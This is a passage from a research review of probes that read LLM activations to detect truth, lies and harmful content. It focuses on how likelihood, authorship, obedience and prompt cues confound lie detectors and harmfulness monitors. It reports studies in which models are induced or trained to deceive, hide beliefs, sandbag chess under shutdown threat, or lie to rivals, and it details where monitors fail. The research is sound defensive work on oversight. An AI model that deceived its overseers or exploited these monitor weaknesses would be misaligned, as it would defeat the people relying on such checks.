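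They also tested whether the directions affected the model's answers by shifting the activations of false translations towards "true", or those of true translations towards "false". They then measured how much of the normal difference between the model's answers to true and false statements the shift produced. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. Every direction in the table is a difference between class averages.

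| Training data for the direction | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons in both directions | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| *likely* | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction from text with no truth value was surprisingly effective, and in the 13B model it was more effective than the direction from number comparisons. The researchers couldn't fully explain this, but cited the close match between truth and probability in the translations as a possible reason. The same intervention on negated translations would have been more informative.

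The experiments make it unlikely that the best of these probes depended on likelihood alone, but the probes may still have used it in part. The *likely* texts differ from factual statements in form as well as content, and a direction for the surprisal of one final token may not match the direction for the likelihood of a whole statement. Asvin G. and Lindsey later found that directions for surprisal change with the kind of text, which makes such a mismatch plausible.

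### Probing OPT on statements it wrote

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran one of the first tests on statements written by the probed model. They recognised that sentence probability is related to truth, but argued that their classifier was more reliable because probability also depends on sentence length and word frequency. That is a reason to prefer the classifier to raw probability, but the classifier may still use likelihood as one of its cues.

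Azaria and Mitchell's training data covered six topics. For five of them, they filled templates with facts from tables and made false versions by substituting random values. ChatGPT wrote the true and false statements for the science topic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that some false statements were absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies to get around. The classifier was a small neural network that took the last token's activation as input. When Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the one left out, its average accuracy at the best layer was 83% for Llama 2 7B and 71% for OPT-6.7B.

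*Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that this training set contained only affirmative statements, and reports Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier finding that the classifier failed on negated ones. The classifier could have failed because it relied on a likelihood cue, or because it never learned what "not" does.

Azaria and Mitchell obtained model-written statements by giving OPT-6.7B a true statement from outside the dataset and letting it write the next sentence. Three people checked the results. According to Servedio and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell removed "non-factual" responses, which left 245 statements. "Non-factual" presumably means making no checkable claim, since removing all the false sentences would have left only true ones to classify. The results therefore apply only to the sentences by OPT that make a clear factual claim.

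On these sentences, the classifier reached its highest AUROC, 0.76, at layer 28. A classifier of the same design using activations from BERT, an older language model, reached 0.60. If about half of the 245 statements were true, the 95% interval around 0.76 from sampling error alone is roughly 0.70 to 0.82. This interval is well above chance but too wide to support conclusions about small differences between layers.

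OPT wrote both the true and the false sentences, so authorship couldn't reveal which were true. Likelihood still could, if OPT assigned higher probability to the true ones. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier needed an unusually high threshold, between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the layer, because it gave many false sentences high truth scores. A probe that responded to the familiarity of OPT's own text instead of truth would do the same. But the BERT classifier needed a threshold of 0.94 even though BERT hadn't written the sentences. The change from short templates to free prose may be enough to explain the high thresholds.

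In a harder test, Servedio and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B answer each trivia question ten times and kept the questions on which about half the answers were correct. Probes trained and tested on these answers had an average accuracy of only 56 to 59%, depending on the model and layer, though they did better on template statements whose false versions the researchers had selected for low perplexity. Selecting questions this way removes much of the usual likelihood gap between correct and incorrect answers, but it also restricts the test to facts the model is unsure of. The low accuracy could therefore come from the missing likelihood cue or from weak knowledge.

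### Truth is harder to read in improbable text

If truth probes depend on likelihood, they might fail on improbable text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on statements they had altered without changing the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them and reversed the labels. For each altered dataset, they measured the text's average perplexity and a truth probe's AUROC, then fitted a line through the results.

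| Dataset | AUROC slope against perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.47 |
| True-False (Azaria and Mitchell's data) | −0.43 |

AUROC fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets, but the exact slopes, and therefore the ranking of the datasets, are less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Haller and colleagues give slopes of −0.53 for MMLU and −0.46 for True-False. They also describe the slopes as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1.

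The finding is weaker evidence that probes use likelihood as a shortcut than it seems. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so the drop means that the activations for garbled statements separate true from false less clearly, not that an old probe failed on unfamiliar text. The model also did worse when it was asked whether each statement was true, with no probe involved.

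A likelihood probe would not necessarily fail on such text either. If an alteration adds 2 nats to the surprisal of every statement, the true statements are still more probable than the false ones by the same margin, and the probe's AUROC doesn't change. AUROC falls only if the alteration shrinks the difference between the classes or adds variation that obscures it. A probe that detects truth would also get worse if typos kept the model from recognising the names in a statement, so the decline is consistent with either kind of probe.

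Translating the statements sharply lowered the AUROC on True-False without measurably raising perplexity, so improbability can't be the only reason AUROC falls. Negating them changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the newly trained non-linear probe. Negated statements therefore still carried information about truth, and the earlier failure on them came from what the original classifier had learned.

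### The missing reversal in GENIES

Whether a classifier relies on likelihood should depend on how well likelihood predicts its training labels. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called GENIES to test this on reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose the better of two responses to an instruction. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the results apply to truth probes only by analogy.

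Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B as a reward model on one kind of task and tested it on another, for 69 pairs of tasks. They compared its choices with those of a "perplexity heuristic", which always chooses the response with the lower perplexity. The reward model agreed with the heuristic on 70% of test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. It was also more accurate on tasks where the heuristic was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.7. The model seems to have learned to prefer probable text.

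Two further checks counted against that explanation. If the reward models had learned the perplexity rule from their training data, they should have followed it more closely when it had worked better there. But the rule's success in training only weakly predicted how often the models made the same mistakes as the rule, with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers then trained models on tasks where the better response usually had the *higher* perplexity. A model that had learned likelihood as a shortcut should then prefer improbable responses and be less accurate where the perplexity rule does well. The researchers found no such reversal, and the positive correlation between the models' accuracy and the rule's disappeared.

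Clymer and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation. Many of the reversed datasets were narrow, and in some the better responses shared the same words, which gave the model an easier shortcut. They suggest that training may favour features common in ordinary text, such as a helpful or agreeable character, without the model using perplexity itself. If so, matching the average likelihood of a truth probe's two classes could still leave them differing in other features of typical text.

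### Separating a truth probe from a likelihood probe

High accuracy on ordinary true and false statements can't settle which property a probe detects. The two kinds of probe make different predictions once truth and likelihood vary independently:

| Test of an already trained probe | Pure likelihood probe | Pure truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements that are equally probable to the model | AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC |
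| Statements whose false versions are more probable, such as many negations | AUROC below 0.5 | High AUROC |
| True statements only, divided into probable and improbable ones | Separates them | Does not separate them |
| Non-factual text with probable or improbable endings | Separates them | Does not separate them |

Most real probes will probably fall between the columns, so the size of each effect matters more than a pass or fail. Researchers should compute likelihood with the probed model itself, in the same context, and report the AUROC of that likelihood alone next to the probe's. If the probe uses only the final token, they should also check that token's surprisal separately, because it can differ greatly between two statements with the same average surprisal. Later stress tests of lie detectors use similar comparisons.

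Testing an existing probe on negated statements shows which cue it learned, while training a new probe on them shows whether the activations contain information about the statements' truth. These are different questions, so Levinstein and Herrmann's result doesn't conflict with Haller and colleagues'.

Even a probe that passes all four tests might detect what people commonly believe instead of what is true. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and note that their data can't separate the two. Negating the statements doesn't help, because most people also believe that Paris is not in Spain. Separating truth from common belief requires false statements that many people believe and true ones that many reject, on topics where there is good reason to think the model has learned the correct answer.

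## How can likelihood and authorship pass for honesty?

Honesty probes can use more shortcuts than truth probes, because researchers usually have to make a model lie to collect examples. The instruction or role that produces the lie also changes how probable each answer is, whether the answer follows the prompt, and sometimes whether the model wrote it in that context. Several published probes respond strongly to such differences. It is harder to say how much likelihood contributes, because in most experiments it changes together with something else.

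### Where honest and dishonest examples come from

An honesty probe's label describes how a statement relates to what the model believes, unlike a truth probe's label, which describes only the statement. Researchers commonly call a reply a lie if the model believes it is false. They can't observe the belief, so they check what the model answers when it has no reason to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question twice, once after a prompt encouraging honesty and once after one encouraging lying.

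The table compares this method with others, most of which von Klinski and colleagues describe in their review of earlier probes. The entries in the last column follow from each dataset's design and are not measurements.

| Source of the examples | Probe or dataset | Author | Prompt | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same true statements after opposite instructions | Zou and colleagues; Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Same | Differs | Lower after the instruction to lie |
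| Role-play in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Same | Differs | Depends on the scenario |
| True and false statements prefilled after a request for a fact | Chat version of Marks and Tegmark's truth probe | Same | Same | Usually higher for true statements, but lower for true negated ones |
| Replies the model samples after instructions to be honest or to lie | Cooney and colleagues | Same | Differs | Probably lower for lies, which can take many forms |
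| Honest and dishonest replies to the same messages | DolusChat, by Cundy and Gleave | Depends on how the lies arose | Same | Probably lower for lies written under an instruction the probe doesn't see |
| "Yes" and "No" in reply to one question about the model | MacDiarmid and colleagues; Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Same | Same | Higher for the model's usual answer |

In the first of these designs, Zou and colleagues place each true scientific statement after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be untruthful, so even the examples labelled dishonest are true. Since both classes contain the same sentences, neither truth nor authorship can separate them. But a true sentence disobeys the instruction to be untruthful and is less probable after it. If the last word of a statement has a probability of 0.9 after the honest instruction and 0.05 after the untruthful one,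 its surprisal rises from 0.1 to 3.0 nats. A probe can therefore separate the classes by the instruction itself, by obedience or by likelihood.

DolusChat avoids the difference in prompts by pairing an honest and a dishonest reply to the same system and user messages. However, some of its lies come from an additional instruction to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.94 for a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. The detector separated instructed lies from honest replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished lies told without an instruction. If the detector processes an instructed lie without the instruction that produced it, the lie is off-policy and probably less expected than the honest reply. Likelihood could then explain why instructed lies were easier to detect. The uninstructed lies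 may also be milder. In one example, the supposedly deceptive reply disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the honest one.

### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues wanted falsehoods that models produce without an instruction to lie, so they wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as an astrologer, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a medieval physician. Each prompt describes the persona without stating its answers to the test questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in one short sentence, once as the relevant persona and once as a default assistant. Half of the resulting 8,916 answers are honest ones from the default assistant.

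The researchers define a lie as an answer that contradicts the default assistant's belief, even if it expresses what the persona believes. This definition is debatable because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case the answer isn't a lie in the usual sense. Under this definition, the persona experiments test whether probes track the assistant's beliefs, so a probe that tracks the persona's beliefs fails.

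Every answer is on-policy under the prompt that produced it, but the honest answers are more probable. Von Klinski and colleagues report a mean log-likelihood of −1.68 for honest answers and −3.35 for lies. These are probably totals for whole answers rather than per-token averages. The models always chose the most probable next token, and an average of −3.35 nats per token would mean that this token typically had a probability of about 3.5%, which is implausibly low for text generated this way. If the figures are totals, longer lies could account for part of the gap.

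The honest answer was more probable than the other answer to the same question in 83.1% of pairs. The share ranged from 61.5% for the persona of a chemist who believes in phlogiston to 94.1% for that of a Nazi governor of New York. A rule that always picked the more probable answer would find most of the honest ones without using activations. The same model wrote both answers, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The default assistant may be more predictable than the personas, which would fit Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that output entropy was lowest for the assistant.

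### Both answers under one prompt

The system prompt reveals the label in this data, so von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers under the persona's prompt. In this test, which they call shared-persona prefill, the lie stays on-policy and the honest answer becomes a prefill. In another condition, they put both answers under the assistant's prompt, so the lie is the prefill instead.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with honest answers as the positive class. The last three columns come from separate tests, described below, in which the correct answer is improbable, contradicts the persona's belief or violates an instruction.

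| Probe | Original prompts | Persona prompt | Assistant prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Truth probe in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou, opposite instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, opposite instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
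| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave, DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
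| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the persona's prompt, Goldowsky-Dill's opposite-instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and Cooney's follow-up probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The DolusChat probe and the chat-format truth probe barely changed. Some declines were larger on the Gemma models. Zou's probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, and the chat-format truth probe, which had been stable on Llama, fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

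These results seem to depend on which answer fits the prompt. Prefilled text alone can't explain them, because one answer in each pair is also a prefill under the assistant's prompt, yet seven of the nine earlier probes scored higher under that prompt than under the persona's.

### Why the prefill test can't isolate likelihood

Moving both answers to the persona's prompt makes the honest answer less probable, disobedient to the prompt and off-policy all at once. Suppose these properties add up in a probe's score. Let $a$ be the contribution of truth, $b$ of likelihood, $c$ of obedience and $d$ of being on-policy. If the properties differ by the same amounts under both prompts, the average score of honest answers minus that of lies is

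$$D_{\text{persona}} = a - b - c - d \qquad D_{\text{assistant}} = a + b + c + d$$

Half the sum of the two results is $a$, and half their difference is $b + c + d$. No combination of the two results gives $b$ alone. If $a = 1$ and the other three add up to 1.5, the two results are −0.5 and 2.5, whether likelihood contributes all of the 1.5 or none of it.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built further tests. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains 16 rounds of questions in which wrong answers earn a point, and the assistant answers wrongly in 14 of them. In the next round, the wrong answer has a mean log-likelihood of −0.001 and the correct one −4.383, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.9% and 1.2%. The earlier probes scored between 0.399 and 1.000, so some of them don't classify probable answers as honest.

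A high score on this test is less informative than it looks. Every question comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches it. The wrong answer also earns the point, so a probe could fail by responding to the incentive rather than to likelihood.

The persona-belief test introduces a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the system prompt requires a format such as square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test. The exception, Goldowsky-Dill's self-description probe, scored far below chance on the original persona data.

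Obedience is a plausible shortcut because it can help a probe fit many training datasets. In Zou's data, a true statement disobeys an instruction to be untruthful. Even in the chat truth probe's data, a false statement disobeys the request "Please state a fact". But the compliance test may not isolate obedience either, since the wrong kind of bracket is probably also an unlikely token.

Reliance on likelihood does not seem to explain the failures under the persona's prompt, because most of the probes that failed the likelihood test did not fail there. Across the nine earlier probes on Llama, the rank correlation between scores under the persona's prompt and scores on the likelihood test, calculated from the table, is about −0.2. The correlation with compliance test scores is also about −0.2. With so few probes, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The DolusChat probe scored lowest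 of all on the compliance test but highest among the earlier probes under the persona's prompt. On Gemma 4, Cooney's follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

One candidate is the voice of the text. Asked about the Moon landing, the assistant cites overwhelming evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist says the government obviously faked it. Changing the system prompt doesn't change these sentences, so every honest answer is still in the assistant's voice and every lie is still in a persona's. A probe that detects assistant-like prose could score well under either prompt, which might help explain the stability of the DolusChat probe. The three additional tests can't detect this problem because their answers are single words, numbers or fixed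 sentences.

### When a reversed score looks like hidden truth

An AUROC far below 0.5 could suggest that the model has hidden or lost the truth, but it may only mean that the probe learned a cue that now points the other way. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always agree, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish them. With rivals, they are always opposite. For the same probe scores,

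$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still readable from the activations, but the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have detected a copy of the bit carried over from the prompt.

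The probe uses the activations just before the answer begins, so authorship plays no part in this result, though likelihood might. For a model that always lies to rivals, the expected answer is also its most probable answer, so a probe trained on allies could be tracking what the model is about to output. Jayabahu changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 from one conversation to the next, so the probe couldn't succeed by associating truth with a particular letter.

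Training a new probe for each prompt can also make the model seem to have changed. With one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies.

### Training on correct answers that disobey

To break the link between truth, likelihood and obedience, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on different data: simple statements, negated statements and "forced-opposite" questions. For example, a forced-opposite system prompt might instruct the model always to answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers prefill both "Yes" and "No" and label "Yes" as honest. The obedient wrong answer gets more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers.

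These examples make obedience a worse shortcut, but it still correlates with truth. If a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as disobedience, a probe that tracked only obedience would still classify two-thirds of the training data correctly, because the three groups have equal weight. But it would get all the forced-opposite questions wrong, so training should strongly favor a cue that works on all three groups.

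The new probe was the only one to score at least 0.900 for all three models under both the original and the persona's prompts. But much of its advantage over the original truth probe came from using a different token. The table shows the changes on Llama in order, with the same two topics throughout.

| Version of the truth probe | Persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Final token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
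| End-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Switching to the token that ends the assistant's turn raised the persona score by 0.29, while the forced-opposite questions raised it by 0.09. Those questions were decisive on the compliance test, which closely resembles them.

The remedy doesn't show which shortcut caused the earlier failures, because forced-opposite questions reverse likelihood and obedience together. The new probe also works less well for some personas than for others. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693 under the persona's prompt, and the DolusChat probe averaged 0.934 there, compared with 0.900 for the new probe. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, although real conversations may drift gradually towards a persona.

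### Removing entropy leaves most of the signal

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a result that seems at first to count against likelihood as an explanation. Kumar trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using datasets of factual questions, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's beliefs. If the probes had merely detected the model's uncertainty, removing the variation linked to the entropy of its predictions should have made them much worse. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the largest drop in AUROC was 0.0038, from 0.9990 to 0.9952. The probes' scores also correlated only weakly with entropy, at most 0.454 in either direction.

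The entropy in this experiment is a poor measure of a reply's likelihood because Kumar computed it at the reply's last token, where it measures only the uncertainty in the model's prediction of what comes next. A model can assign low probability to the words throughout a reply and still predict with near certainty that the reply has ended.

Kumar also took the prediction from the probe's own layer rather than from the model's output, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. In eight of the twelve combinations, the average entropy was between 10.7 and 11.9 for both honest and deceptive replies. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a uniform prediction would have an entropy of 12.5 nats. If Kumar's values are in nats, most of these predictions were close to uniform and can't have reflected the model's uncertainty.

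Even a perfect adjustment for entropy would leave other cues, such as the style of the reply and the instruction that produced it. Kumar's results suggest that the instruction was the main cue. In the factual dataset, 29 to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe did about as well on these failed lies as on successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, but thinks it is more likely detecting the type of prompt.

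The probes also generalized poorly to new styles. When Kumar told the largest model to answer like a pirate, in slang or in one of six other styles, the average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.485. Adding four of these styles to the training data gave an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. However, this experiment used a different layer, where the original probe already reached 0.921 on the same held-out styles, so the added training data explains only the rise from 0.921 to 0.983.

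### Do on-policy lies solve the problem?

If detectors fail because they train on text the model didn't write, training them on the model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026). They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 on-policy settings. For example, a model defended a client against facts it had stated correctly elsewhere, played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, or gave a false explanation for an answer it had copied from a hint.

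The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a given transcript. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely above the result of asking the model. Combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred mostly between settings that looked alike, such as from denying an ability to draw text pictures to playing chess badly.

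On-policy training text is therefore not enough to make a lie detector generalise. Hopkins and colleagues can't show whether off-policy text makes generalisation worse, because they added some off-policy data and report no detector trained only on such text. They also fine-tuned the models to answer a question instead of training probes on activations.

Using the model's own words removes one difference between the honest and dishonest classes but can leave others. In the chess example, the honest move follows a description of a strong player, while the dishonest move follows a threat to delete the model's weights if it plays too well. Both moves are on-policy, but the prompt reveals the label. The labels were also a problem, since checking them with GPT-5 changed about a quarter. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of the supposed lies were changes of belief or explanations the model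 couldn't know were false.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar failure when they removed the instruction to lie. They trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user was female. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning, but the models denied them in their answers. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. Training had made the denial the model's normal answer, so a detector could have failed because it relied on lies being improbable. It could also have failed because it relied on the instruction to lie, and Cooney and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations.

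*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B told under instruction with lies it told spontaneously. In the spontaneous scenarios, every system prompt contained an incentive to deceive, such as a fine for reporting a factory accident, and another model judged whether each answer was honest. Llama wrote both the honest and the deceptive answers, without being instructed to do either. A probe on the answer tokens still reached an AUROC of 0.981. At the last prompt token, before the answer began, it reached only 0.604, so most of the signal came from the answer itself.

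The spontaneous and instructed lies also differed from honest answers along partly similar directions. Averaged over the answer's tokens, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, where the model left out a relevant fact. Chance would give about 0.011. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.052 for fabrications and 0.008 for omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999.

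The shared direction could represent dishonesty, but it could also reflect surprisal or a style common to evasive answers, which Luikham didn't control for. Likelihood is a less convincing explanation for omissions than for fabrications. In these scenarios, the judge gave Llama an average score of 6 out of 100 for fabrication and 50 for omission. Omissions were therefore fairly normal and probably didn't have very high surprisal, yet their direction overlapped considerably with the one from instructed lies.

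## Are probes for harmful content and hallucination affected?

Many harmfulness datasets probably let a probe detect who wrote a reply, but this is mostly an inference from how researchers build the datasets. The closest direct test suggests that probes trained on other writers' text also work on the model's own, and that switching datasets hurts their performance more than switching writers. The evidence on hallucination is better because models make things up without being told to, so researchers can compare true and false claims by the same author.

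### Where harmful replies come from

A safety-trained model rarely produces harmful replies or lies in its ordinary output, so researchers usually get harmful replies elsewhere, sometimes from an altered version of the same model. They can easily get refusals and answers to harmless questions from the model itself. A dataset that combines the two sources therefore confounds harmfulness with authorship.

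*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a mixture of this kind, with 8,797 examples. The harmful class contains harmful questions, some with helpful answers from an "abliterated" model, a version of Qwen3-8B that no longer refuses. The harmless class contains refusals of harmful questions and answers to harmless ones. The probe reached 91% test accuracy, but it could have learned an even simpler cue than authorship, because among harmful questions with answers, the label depends only on whether the answer is a refusal.

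Harmful replies from an altered version of the probed model are similar in style to the original model's text, but they are still off-policy. If the original model refuses 99 times in 100, the first word of a compliant answer has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats. Later words may be quite predictable once the answer has begun, so the likelihood gap could be concentrated in the opening.

Some datasets avoid the mixture. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives every request, toxic or not, an artificial compliant reply and an artificial refusal. In StreamGuardBench, introduced in *Kelp* (2025), the monitored model answers every request and another model labels the answers. Its harmful and harmless replies therefore have the same author, but the request still helps to predict the label.

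### Probes on requests

A probe that processes only requests can't use the probed model's authorship as a shortcut, because the model doesn't write the requests. Such a probe can still learn features other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation to separate malicious requests from ordinary instructions. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. On a malicious dataset the classifiers had not encountered, accuracy fell as low as 0%, meaning that every request was labelled harmless.

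A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also right more than 95% of the time on most dataset pairs. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. That was nearly enough to fit their training data, so the failure doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm.

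Training on more datasets gives less dramatic results. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks and held out each in turn. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUROC of malicious-request classifiers fell by 0.08 to 0.16 under this kind of test. The dataset-specific features Fomin examined did not causally explain the drop. In David and Fomin's own experiments, adding an instruction to classify the request raised the AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 0.04, even when the classes were called just "A" and "B". They don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

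These weaknesses carry over to replies, because a probe on a reply can usually also use the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that nearly every harmful reply in typical datasets is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can do well by judging the request and ignoring the reply. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) raises the same problem and adds test replies that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. When all the replies have the same author, authorship can't explain a high score, but the request still can.

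### Training on other writers' text

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether harmfulness probes need the model's own text, in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They trained probes for seven reasoning models, either on messages from public safety datasets or on each model's own reasoning. In every test, the probe used a request and the model's own reasoning about it to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. Another model, WildGuard, labeled those replies.

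The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across all tokens.

| Training data | Max pooling | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Public messages in chat format | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Public messages inside a question about harm | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Public replies inside that question, without the requests | 0.88 | 0.53 |

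With max pooling, training on the model's own text raised the AUROC by only 0.02 compared with training on public messages. All the test reasoning was the model's own, so a probe that detected only authorship would have scored 0.5. The result was weaker without the requests, which suggests that they supplied part of the signal.

Changing the dataset mattered much more. Probes trained on public messages from WildGuardMix averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on requests from that dataset's test set but 0.66 on requests from another dataset, Aegis. For Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.31. The model wrote the reasoning in both tests, so a change of author can't explain the decline.

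Other results on public datasets show that a harmfulness probe can work without the model's own text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.83 for a probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the labelled replies in BeaverTails. The model can't have written any of those replies, because the dataset appeared in 2023, before LLaMA-3.1 existed.

None of these experiments tests a probe trained on the model's own refusals and other writers' harmful replies, which is the mixture that causes the concern. In the public datasets, other writers produced both the harmful and the harmless replies, so the probes could not learn to distinguish the model's text from everyone else's. A direct test would compare a probe trained on the mixture with one trained on replies from a single source, using harmful replies the model wrote. No published study appears to have done this. Chrabąszcz and colleagues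 compared their probes with language models acting as judges, not with perplexity, so their results also don't show how much of the signal could come from likelihood.

### When every misaligned transcript is foreign

The same problem affects a model's explicit reports about authorship. Some safety evaluations give a model a prefilled transcript in which an AI system has begun to do something seriously harmful, then check whether the model continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* adds a question after the continuation about whether the model wrote the earlier assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these transcripts.

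The 88% figure has no matching false-positive rate, because the researchers had no seriously misaligned transcripts that Opus had written itself. A model could reach 88% by recognising text it didn't write, or by labelling all misaligned text as not its own. These two behaviours would give different results only on misaligned transcripts the model had written, most of which it would label as its own if it were recognising authorship.

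Opus may well use content to judge whether it wrote a text. In one example, the assistant turn is prefilled with boasts about committing fraud, and Opus replies that these are "not things I would actually say" because it doesn't hack emails. This inference from its character would lead to the same answer even if Opus had written the words.

Ordinary transcripts can show whether a model distinguishes its own programming sessions from other models', as the preference benchmark described earlier does for short answers, but not how it would react to its own misconduct. They also show that a high rate of "not me" answers can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for nearly all the programming sessions it judged, including most of its own successful ones.

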